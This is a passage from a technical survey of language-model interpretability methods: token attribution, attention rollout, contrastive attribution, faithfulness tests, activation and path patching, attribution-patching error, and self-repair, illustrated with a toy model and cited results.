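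If we hold the toy model's attention weights fixed, LRP assigns 6 of the 7 units of relevance to "France" through the head and the remaining 1 to "is". It assigns "is" no relevance for supplying the query that directed three quarters of the head's attention to "France". Variants of LRP differ in how they handle steps like computing the attention weights.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that have the same output for every input. Gradients are the same for both networks because they obey the chain rule, but LRP replaces them with larger steps that generally don't. This is a clear defect if we only want to know how the output depends on the input. It is less clearly a defect if we want to know how a particular network works, since two networks can compute the same function in different ways.

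### Erasure and Shapley values

The most direct test is to erase a token, run the model again and measure how far the logit falls. This takes one extra forward pass per token. In the toy model, replacing "France" with a zero vector lowers the logit of "Paris" from 7 to 1, and replacing only "is" lowers it from 7 to 4. These drops of 6 and 3 add up to 9, more than the original logit of 7, because both include the part of the logit that depends on the two tokens together.

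Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide such joint effects among the tokens. To compute them, we start with every token erased, restore the tokens one at a time, and average each token's contribution over all possible orders. If we restore "France" first, it adds 4 and "is" then adds 3. In the other order, "is" adds 1 and "France" then adds 6. The averages are 5 for "France" and 2 for "is".

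| Method | "France" | "is" | Sum | Cost for *n* tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 7.65 | 2.65 | 10.30 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 5.35 | 1.65 | 7 | 20 to 300 gradient computations |
| LRP, attention fixed | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 forward and 1 modified backward pass |
| Erasure | 6 | 3 | 9 | *n* + 1 forward passes |
| Shapley values | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2ⁿ forward passes if exact |

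All five methods rank "France" first, but its lead ranges from twofold with erasure to sixfold with LRP. More calculation wouldn't settle which method is right. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients assign the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value all along the path, while Shapley values assign 1/2 to each input. They concede that the choice between these answers seems somewhat subjective.

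Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for real prompts, since even 30 tokens have more than a billion subsets. SHAP, the best-known version, estimates the values from a sample of those subsets. LIME, a related method, randomly alters the input many times and fits a small linear model to the results. *AtMan* (2023) estimates that both methods need several hundred thousand forward passes and calls this impractical for large language models.

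Erasing a token can also break the sentence, a problem that more computing power doesn't solve. Without "France", the prompt reads "The capital of is", so if "Paris" becomes less likely, the cause may be the missing country or the broken sentence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires faithful scores to predict the effects of some set of valid interventions within a stated tolerance. For masking, validity means that the model saw masked contexts in training. Gradients fail the prediction requirement because sensitivity to tiny changes doesn't predict the effect of larger ones, and perturbation methods fail the validity requirement. Replacing "France" with "Japan" keeps the sentence natural, but then the score measures only how France differs from Japan.

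### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights seem to show how much a prediction depends on each input token, since they are positive, add up to 1 and require no extra computation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether they do, mostly using recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and had one attention layer just before the output.

"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words of each text by attention and compared this ranking with rankings by gradient and by erasure, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For recurrent networks, the average correlation on each dataset was between 0.08 and 0.47 for gradients and between 0.05 and 0.44 for erasure. With a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. A likely reason is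 that a recurrent network mixes neighbouring words into every position, so a high weight on the position of "waste" also reflects the words around it.

Jain and Wallace then looked for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. In one negative film review, the trained weights emphasised "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was", and the model's output was 0.01 with either set of weights. They argued that "waste" therefore can't be the explanation.

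Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but rejected the second argument. The component that computes a model's attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had inserted other weights by hand, separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce them. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 tokens, and the model reduces each review to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Attention might also provide one explanation of a prediction even if others exist.

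Wiegreffe and Pinter also showed that some of the datasets were poor tests. On a news dataset, making all attention weights equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a model hardly needs attention, changing the attention weights can't reveal much. To see whether trained weights contain useful information, they used them in a simple network that processed each word separately. On hospital records of possible diabetes patients, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned and 0.753 with weights from the recurrent model. It scored 0.503 with weights they had trained to differ from the recurrent model's while giving similar predictions. On another medical dataset, however, weights trained this way did as well as the recurrent model's.

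Attention weights are not arbitrary, but one model's weights can be useful to another model without identifying what the first model relied on. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why one would use attention to get faithful scores for input tokens when other methods exist for that purpose. The case for raw weights is even weaker in a Transformer, because it has many heads in many layers and the upper layers attend to vectors that already mix several tokens.

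### Following information through the layers

One repair keeps the attention weights but adds what they leave out. A head's output is the sum of the vectors $a_{ij}\,x_jW_{OV}$, so a token's contribution depends on the transformed vector as well as on the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed to measure the length of the product:

$$c_{ij} = \|a_{ij}\,x_jW_{OV}\|$$

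In the toy model, the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the transformed vectors are $(0,4)$ and $(0,0)$. The contributions are therefore 3 and 0, so "is" adds nothing to the head's output even though it receives a quarter of the attention.

This happens in real models too. BERT, an encoder from 2018 in which every position can attend to every other, gives very large attention weights to the token that separates two passages. Earlier work had found that changing these weights barely affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and found that the transformed vectors of separator tokens tended to be small where their weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. A head can therefore attend to a separator and add almost nothing. Common words also tended to have small transformed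 vectors, but their attention weights showed no relation to frequency.

Length is still an imperfect measure because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Ferrando and colleagues describe a variant that instead scores each vector by how close it is to the head's total output.

These scores cover a single layer. To get back to the input tokens, one has to combine the layers, and the usual way is attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Rollout averages the attention matrices of all heads in a layer into one matrix $\bar A$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results over the layers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) writes the mixing step with equal shares:

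$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$ that rollout traces back to input token $j$. Computing it takes one forward pass and some matrix products. The same 2020 paper also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow between two positions. Attention flow is rarely used because its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

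Rollout assumes that tokens combine linearly in proportion to attention weights, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) points out. It ignores the feed-forward blocks and fixes the share of the residual stream at one half, regardless of the lengths of the vectors. If the toy model has 12 layers, all with attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, rollout assigns "France" 37.5% of the last position after one layer and 99.6% after 12. The share grows because "France" is in the first position, which can attend only to itself, so each further layer shifts more of the total to it. Rollout would give the same figure even if the heads added almost nothing to the residual stream.

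Rollout also gives the same scores whichever output token we ask about. The AtMan paper adapted rollout to generative models and found large artefacts near the end of the image part of the input, possibly because each position can attend only to earlier ones. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, rollout reached an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan, which suppresses the attention to one token at a time. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) makes a more modest claim for rollout, treating it as a description of how attention spreads information, without claiming that the hidden states evolve in the same way.

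Better scores for each layer improve rollout. Ferrando and colleagues report that rollout-style methods built on norms or distances did well on classification benchmarks compared with gradients and erasure. Other researchers drop rollout and expand the whole model into a sum of linear terms, one per input token, much as Golden did. Like LRP with fixed attention, this sum omits the tokens' influence on the attention weights. Rollout also doesn't apply directly to the linear attention layers of recent models, which have no softmax attention matrix to multiply.

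### Why "Paris" rather than "Rome"?

A language model assigns a logit to each of tens of thousands of tokens, and a token's logit can be high for several reasons at once. "Paris" fits after "The capital of France is" because a noun can follow, the noun should name a city, and the city should be French. An attribution for "Paris" mixes all three reasons. Ferrando and colleagues add that probability is split among many near-synonyms, which doesn't happen in a classifier with two labels.

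Contrastive attribution narrows the question by choosing an alternative $o$ and explaining the difference between two logits:

$$A_i^{\text{contrast}} = \|\nabla_{x_i}\big(f_w(x) - f_o(x)\big)\|$$

Ferrando and colleagues credit this contrastive approach to Yin and Neubig (2022), and it also works with the other methods. In the toy model, integrated gradients attributes 1.65 of the 7 units behind "Paris", or 24%, to "is". The logit of "Paris" exceeds that of "Rome" by 3, and the method attributes only 0.32 of that difference, or 11%, to "is". This share is smaller because "is" contributes most of the same amount to "Rome", and that part cancels. The share also depends on the alternative token. It rises to 33% when "the" replaces "Rome", because "is" directly raises the logits of city names relative to that of "the".

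### What an attribution score can't tell us

For some methods, there is no general justification for inferring from a token's high score that changing the token would change the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

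Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows near an input, for example whether its output rises or falls as one feature increases. The user sees only the attribution scores. Let sensitivity be the probability of recognising a falling model and specificity the probability of recognising a rising one, each for the worst case among the possible models. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

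A coin flip achieves 0.5 and 0.5, so the guarantee is no better than for guessing.

The theorem requires the feature to vary continuously around the input, with part of the baseline outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. It also requires a class of models that can behave in any piecewise linear way outside that neighbourhood, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. The case of a single feature shows why the theorem holds, because completeness then forces the score to equal $f(x) - f(x')$. A function that rises at $x$ and one that falls there can have the same values at $x$ and $x'$, and so the same score. Even the example in favour of integrated gradients illustrates this. At $x=2$, integrated gradients give the true change from the baseline, 1, but moving $x$ to 1.5 or 2.5 has no effect on the output, which the gradient of 0 correctly shows.

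Despite the theorem, the gradient remains reliable for sufficiently small changes, and most methods are correct for linear models. A complete score also still divides up the change from the baseline, by its own definition. And one can always query the model directly. In an example with ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 evaluations would detect at least 90% of the models that are sensitive to a small change, without false alarms. One forward pass is enough to find out what happens when "Japan" replaces "France".

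The bound also concerns worst-case models, which training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The experiments didn't include language models, whose users more often ask about replacing a whole word than about changing a number slightly.

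### Testing whether attributions are faithful

Most tests of faithfulness delete the tokens with the highest scores and measure how far the prediction drops, or keep only those tokens and measure how much of it remains. These tests also have the problem that the altered inputs are unnatural. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of a test that separated an attribution method's errors from the model's errors or from side effects of altering the data.

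Deletion tests can also favor a method just because it gives every token a high score. Some versions of the test keep more of a token's information the higher its score, so such a method leaves more of the prompt intact. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out this problem and rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information. After this correction, some methods find a small set of tokens that is enough for the prediction, others find broad evidence whose removal hurts the prediction, and others spread their scores over nearly all the tokens.

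With large models, removing the right passage may change little because the model knows the answer anyway. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) met this limit with every method it tried on a set of biographies. A small drop can therefore mean that the attribution is wrong or that the model answered from memory. (Low contributions from the source text can themselves be a sign of hallucination, a use covered later.)

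Planted cues allow a more reliable test because the experimenter knows what was added. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) adds text that points to a particular answer, then asks the model which added pieces it relied on. A statement is wrong if it omits a piece that influenced the answer or lists one that didn't. The score is 1 minus the mean of these two error rates, so a model that always claims to have used the cue gets 0.5. One could score token attributions the same way. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence, obtained with other methods, that popular attributions have limited ability to reveal spurious cues the investigator doesn't already suspect.

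Researchers also check whether methods agree with each other. Jain and Wallace found that gradients and erasure agreed more with each other than either did with attention. But agreement is weak evidence that methods are right, since they can share a bias, and agreement is often low. Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some barely react when the model's parameters change. They recommend attribution for triage, debugging and first audits, but consider it insufficient for explaining internal computation.

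Results on recent small models support the same conclusion. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) tested four models with at most about a billion weights on prompts where context has to resolve an ambiguity. Standard attribution methods scored lowest for faithfulness, often because they picked out the ambiguous word without showing how the context settled its meaning. Attention averaged 0.23, compared with 0.71 for the paper's own method. The size of the gap deserves some caution because the comparison comes from the paper that introduced the method, and the method also tracks representations across layers.

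### Attribution through a reasoning trace

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The answer then depends on the prompt partly through those steps, and direct attribution to the prompt misses this indirect dependence. Suppose an answer depends 20% on fact A in the prompt and 80% on an intermediate sentence, which in turn depends 10% on A and 90% on fact B, also in the prompt. Direct attribution would show only A. Multiplying the percentages along each path and adding the results for each fact gives 28% for A and 72% for B.

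*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds a graph of such dependencies, using any of five existing attribution methods for each link. On 500 examples from two datasets, with 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the graph beat direct attribution in all 40 deletion comparisons, by 11% on average. On mathematical problems the average gain was 16%. The graph helped with all five methods, which suggests that the gain comes from following the intermediate text rather than from the choice of method. But multiplying shares along paths assumes, much as rollout does, that influence passes through each step in fixed proportions, and an error in one link carries over to everything that depends on it.

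*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends attribution through reasoning to questions about images. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, its method improved one insertion score over other attribution methods by 9.9% when the test altered only image patches and by 18.4% in the joint version of the test. The corresponding deletion scores improved by 7.7% and 29.6%. These perturbation tests indicate that the method ranks tokens better, but they don't measure how closely its scores match the model's actual dependence on each token.

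## Which components does a prediction depend on?

Input attribution links the word "France" to the answer "Paris" but leaves out the heads, feed-forward blocks and neurons in between. We can score these components too. Dividing a logit among them is easy because they all add their outputs to the same residual stream, but it is harder to find out what the model would do without one of them, because removing it can change the outputs of later components.

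### The logit as a sum of contributions

The final vector at the last position $n$ is a sum, and the unembedding is linear, so we can apply it to each term separately. If $u_w$ is the unembedding column for token $w$, its logit is

$$f_w(x) = x_n\cdot u_w + \sum_{\ell,h}\mathrm{head}^{\ell,h}_n\cdot u_w + \sum_{\ell}\mathrm{FFN}^{\ell}_n\cdot u_w$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers and $h$ over the heads in a layer. Each term is a component's direct logit attribution. In the toy model, the embedding of "is" contributes $(1,0)$, the head $(0,3)$ and the feed-forward block $(3,0)$:

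| Component | Paris | Rome | the | Paris − Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| embedding | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| head | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| feed-forward block | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| sum | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The head and the feed-forward block each contribute 3 of the 7 units in the logit for "Paris". But the head alone accounts for "Paris" having a higher logit than "Rome", because the block raises both logits equally. The head contributes nothing to the difference of 4 between "Paris" and "the". Most researchers score differences like these rather than single logits, as in contrastive attribution to input tokens.

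Ferrando and colleagues also describe how to split the sum further, into scores for single neurons and for each position a head reads from. All these scores come from one ordinary forward pass, so direct logit attribution takes very little compute. However, it measures only what a component writes directly towards the answer. The toy neuron would have stayed at 0 without the head, but the head's score doesn't include its effect on the neuron.

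### What normalisation does to the sum

Real models normalise the final vector before the unembedding. With RMSNorm, this divides every term in the sum by the same number $S$, if we hold $S$ at its value from the run we are studying. In the toy model, a final RMSNorm with its learned factors set to 1 would divide $(4,3)$ by 3.54. The logit of "Paris" would then be 1.98, with 0.28 from the embedding and 0.85 from each of the other two components.

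These numbers don't predict what happens when we remove a component, because removing it also changes the divisor $S$. Without the feed-forward block, the final vector is $(1,3)$ and $S$ drops to 2.24. The logit of "Paris" falls by 0.19, less than the 0.85 attributed to the block. The lead of "Paris" over "Rome" grows from 0.85 to 1.34, although the block contributed nothing to that lead.

### Activation patching

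*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure for activation patching as three runs. The first run saves the model's activations on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The second uses a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but restores one activation from the clean run. If the model now predicts "Paris", that activation matters for the prediction.

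To compare components, Zhang and Nanda normalise the logit difference (LD) between "Paris" and "Rome":

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 after patching, the activation restores half of the behaviour.

Patching can only detect components whose activations differ between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what it can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark, and patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt shows where it tracks the language. Comparing prompts that ask for the Colosseum's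 city and its country shows what determines which attribute the model recalls.

Patching can therefore miss an essential component. For example, patching between the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" won't find the components that establish that the answer should be a country, because both prompts need them equally. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using prompts with small differences when exploring, and a wide range of prompts when testing whether an explanation is complete.

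Forms of patching differ in the replacement activation they use, and some need only one prompt. Zero ablation replaces the activation with a zero vector, which is simple but arbitrary, since zero has no special meaning in the model. Mean ablation uses the average activation over many prompts, as in the earlier experiment on capitals. Resampling uses the activation from a run on one other prompt. Researchers can also add random noise to the embeddings of the important words and use the resulting run as the corrupted one, a method used in work on how models recall facts.

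Zhang and Nanda found that noise and word replacement can give quite different results. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL and restored five neighbouring feed-forward blocks at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out when they replaced the subject with another one. They tried restoring several different numbers of blocks, and the peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

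Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the layers inputs unlike any they normally receive. Some evidence comes from sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the model should predict "Mary". Earlier work had established that head 10 of layer 0 in GPT-2 small helps with this task by signalling that "John" occurs twice. With noise, the head appeared to hurt performance, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda don't dismiss all results obtained with noise, but they recommend word replacement because the model still receives an ordinary sentence. In some arithmetic tasks, word replacement gave the sharper peak.

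### Necessary or sufficient?

We can patch in either direction. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Despite the name, noising doesn't require random noise.

The two directions can find different components. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component C that produces the output and depends on A and B:

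| How C depends on A and B | Noising one at a time finds | Denoising one at a time finds |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both | A, B and C | C |
| C needs at least one | C | A, B and C |

A component C may depend on two others, A and B. If C needs both, breaking either one breaks the behaviour, and when both are broken, restoring only one does not repair it. If C needs only one of them, breaking A has no effect as long as B works. Transformers contain both arrangements. A head that relies on an earlier head resembles the first, while heads that back each other up resemble the second.

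Successful denoising of a component also doesn't mean that the prediction depends on that component alone. In another of their examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already reflects the information the head copied. Noising the neuron, the head or either word's embedding disrupts the prediction, which shows that it depends on all of them.

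### How to measure the output

The choice of output measure can make the same component look important or irrelevant. Adding 2 to a token's logit might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. A log-probability changes little once the answer is nearly certain. Accuracy and rank change only when one token overtakes another, so the component that happens to push the answer past a competing token can appear solely responsible.

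Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because it is nearly linear in the components' outputs, and components that raise both answers' logits equally don't affect it. But it can mislead when a patch damages the model generally. The wrong answer is usually the likely one in a corrupted run, so any damage tends to lower its logit and so make the right answer look better. They therefore suggest also checking the two logits separately.

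Some heads, called negative heads, consistently make the correct answer less likely, and a good measure has to detect them too. In the experiments with names, Zhang and Nanda found both known negative heads in GPT-2 small using the logit difference, but only one using probability when they replaced words. Negative heads also make it hard to say how much of a behaviour an explanation covers, because a set of components with half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones can reproduce 100% of the original logit difference. One response is to compare the whole output distribution using the KL divergence, which counts any deviation as an error, even one unrelated to the task.

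### Direct and indirect effects

Patching a component changes everything downstream of it. If we replace the toy head's output with zero, the logit of "Paris" falls from 7 to 1, a total effect of 6. By direct logit attribution, the head contributed only 3 units. The other 3 are an indirect effect, because the neuron no longer receives its input and adds nothing to the logit.

Path patching separates direct and indirect effects by changing the input to only one later component. Suppose we remove the head's output from the vector that reaches the unembedding but leave the neuron's input unchanged. The final vector is then $(4,0)$ and the logit of "Paris" is 4, so the direct effect is 3. If we instead remove the head's output only from the neuron's input, the final vector is $(1,3)$ and the logit is again 4, so the indirect effect is also 3. The head's total effect on the lead of "Paris" over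 "Rome" is 3, all of it direct. The direct and indirect effects add up exactly in the toy model, but they may not in a model with a final normalisation step or with several paths that meet in the same non-linear block.

Path patching can distinguish cases that look the same in ordinary patching. For example, head A might influence the output only through head B, or it might influence the output directly while B reads what A wrote and strengthens or weakens it. Patching either head changes the output in both cases, but patching the direct path from A to the output changes it only in the second case.

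Even a small model has too many paths to test them all. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. At every layer, a path can skip attention or pass through one head, and then skip the feed-forward block or pass through it. That gives 26 options per layer and $26^{12}$, or almost $10^{17}$, paths in total, even ignoring token positions. Researchers therefore start by patching whole residual-stream vectors, then narrow the search to components, and test paths only between the most promising ones.

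### Patching part of a vector

A whole vector can represent several things at once. If we copy a city's vector from one prompt into another, we replace its country along with its language and population. To exchange only one property, we need a direction or a larger subspace that encodes it. If $r$ is a direction of length 1, $h$ the original vector and $h'$ the vector from the other prompt, the patched vector is

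$$\tilde h = h - (h\cdot r)\,r + (h'\cdot r)\,r$$

This exchanges the component along $r$ and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. Some researchers call any exchange of activations between two runs an interchange intervention, and one limited to a subspace a distributed interchange intervention. Distributed alignment search finds the subspace by using gradient descent to adjust $r$ until exchanging the component along it changes the output as it should if $r$ encodes the property. Ferrando and colleagues cite studies that used this search to find directions that causally influence grammar and to change single attributes of entities.

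Researchers disagree about whether a direction found this way is one the model normally uses. Ferrando and colleagues cite Makelov and colleagues as showing that interventions can have second-order effects on later components, and refer to Wu and colleagues for a discussion. A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the first coordinate encodes the country, but later components read only the second, which is 0 for every prompt. One prompt gives $h = (1,0)$ and another gives $h' = (-1,0)$. Replacing all of $h$ with $h'$ has no effect on the output. But patching only along $r = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives $(0,-1)$, which changes the output because the second coordinate is no longer 0. A search that rewards changes in the output could easily select such a direction.

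However, a direction isn't misleading just because no component reads part of it. If the two prompts had given $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, patching along the same $r$ would produce exactly $(-1,-1)$, although the first coordinate is unread. Patching the whole vector as well is a useful check. If only the subspace patch affects the output, it has probably activated a path that the two prompts don't normally use. The check is imperfect because a full patch also exchanges other properties, whose effects might cancel the effect of the country.

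### Attribution patching

Every patch requires a new forward pass. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 144 passes per pair of prompts, and testing all its neurons at just one token position takes 36,864. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate based on a gradient:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M\cdot(a' - a)$$

Here $a$ is the component's activation in the run we would patch, $a'$ is the replacement, and $M$ is the output measure. Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to connections between components. According to Ferrando and colleagues, it scores every connection in the model with two forward passes and one backward pass.

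The estimate is accurate when the output changes in proportion to the activation. It can fail if, for example, the toy neuron outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1. When the head outputs 3, the neuron's activation is 2 and the logit of "Paris" is 6. Removing the head lowers the logit to 1, so the true effect is 5. In the clean run, each unit from the head adds 1 directly and 1 through the neuron, so the estimate is 3 × 2 = 6. In a run where the head is already off, the neuron is inactive, so the estimate is 3 × 1 = 3.

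Integrated gradients can reduce this error by averaging the gradient over steps between $a$ and $a'$. In the example, the slope is 1 over the first unit of the head's output and 2 over the remaining two units, which gives the correct total of 5. But averaging requires many gradient computations for each component, so it saves much less computation.

*AtP* (2024) identifies two situations in which attribution patching underestimates important components. The first is saturated attention, where a head gives nearly all its attention to one token. A small change to a query or key then barely alters the attention weights, although a larger one could shift the attention entirely. The proposed variant, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax after replacing the query or key and uses the gradient only from there on. The second situation arises when large positive and negative effects nearly cancel, so a small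 error in either can make the component look unimportant. AtP\* randomly drops parts of the backward pass so that the same effects don't cancel every time. Patching random groups of the components it ranked low gives an estimate of what the method still misses.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the remaining error to the curvature of the rest of the network. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function tells us almost nothing about it, with a correlation of 0.04. Correcting the estimate with that local curvature produced errors above 750%. They instead add the next term of the Taylor expansion for the whole network:

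$$\hat\Delta_{2} = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta, \qquad \delta = a'-a$$

$H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation. One extra backward pass gives $H\delta$ without computing the full matrix. For large changes, the method splits $\delta$ into several steps and corrects the estimate at each one.

The table shows some of their results. The errors are for the five heads or other components with the largest true effects, and are given relative to the range of true effects. "Names" is the task with John and Mary.

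| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

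Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on the 8-billion-weight model. The multi-step correction works about as well where they could compare the two, and it is still practical at that size. On facts, however, every method in the table still makes large errors. Those tests replaced a word with a random one from the vocabulary, a cruder change than swapping two names. For such changes, the estimates can at best help researchers choose which components to actually patch.

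A single error can matter even when the overall ranking is reasonable. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4, which detects repeated words, had the seventh-largest true effect on the names task. Attribution patching underestimated this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so an explanation limited to 20 heads would have left it out. The correction moved it to 12th. Zhang and Wang suggest computing the size of the correction relative to the first estimate and correcting only the components where this ratio is large. On one model and task, this achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

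### When the rest of the model compensates

Even exact patching can underestimate a component, because later parts of the model may compensate for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when a single attention layer was removed, another layer took over part of its contribution. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the backup restored about 70% of the lost contribution in their experiments. The remaining 30% is often detectable, but it makes the component look much less important than it is in an ordinary run.

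Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same effect for single heads. They replaced a head's output with one from unrelated text and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. In Pythia-1B, run on a million tokens of its training data, many heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the next token better without the head. We therefore can't correct a patching result by assuming that the model always repairs a fixed share of a head's contribution.

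Part of the self-repair comes from the last normalisation rather than from backup components. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. The same thing happened when we removed the feed-forward block from the toy model with RMSNorm. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. They checked one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The divisor shrank for 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with a resampled one, for 99% when they used the mean and for all of them when they used zero. The choice of replacement therefore affects how much repair the experiment produces.

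Another part of the compensation for a removed head comes from neurons in the feed-forward blocks that normally erase some of what earlier components wrote. If a head adds 1 to the correct logit and later neurons subtract 0.7, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has taken over the head's task. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons do most of this erasing, but which neurons these are varied between prompts.

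Later layers also cancel earlier contributions even when no component has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's contribution tended to partly oppose the previous layer's. The average cosine between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, and the lowest was about −0.4. For two contributions of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one.

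An intervention on the earlier layer's contribution tested whether the later layer reacts to it. The later layer's correction grew roughly in proportion to that contribution. Layers further apart mostly did not oppose each other. The opposition developed only during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and visible after 21%.

This makes direct logit attribution harder to interpret, because it can credit a head with a contribution that the next layer largely removes. However, the cosines describe whole vectors and don't measure how much of the contribution to a particular logit disappears. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern. Since researchers developed and tested many of these methods on GPT-2, its results may make contributions look more lasting than they are in newer models.

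Direct attribution measures what a head adds in an ordinary run, while removing the head shows how well the model predicts without it. Both measurements are therefore still valid when self-repair makes them differ. Path patching can help explain the difference, since it lets researchers keep the later components at their original values and then allow them to change one at a time.

### Learning which components matter

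Testing components one at a time misses groups that matter only together, but testing every group is impractical for large models, because $n$ components form $2^n$ possible groups. One alternative is to learn a ranking of components from many interventions on different groups. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives every component a score and trains the scores by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed.

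At each training step, they randomly choose how many components $k$ the model may keep. The scores then determine how much of each component's own activation remains, and the rest comes from a run on another prompt:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,h + (1-\alpha)\,h', \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s+c_k)}}$$

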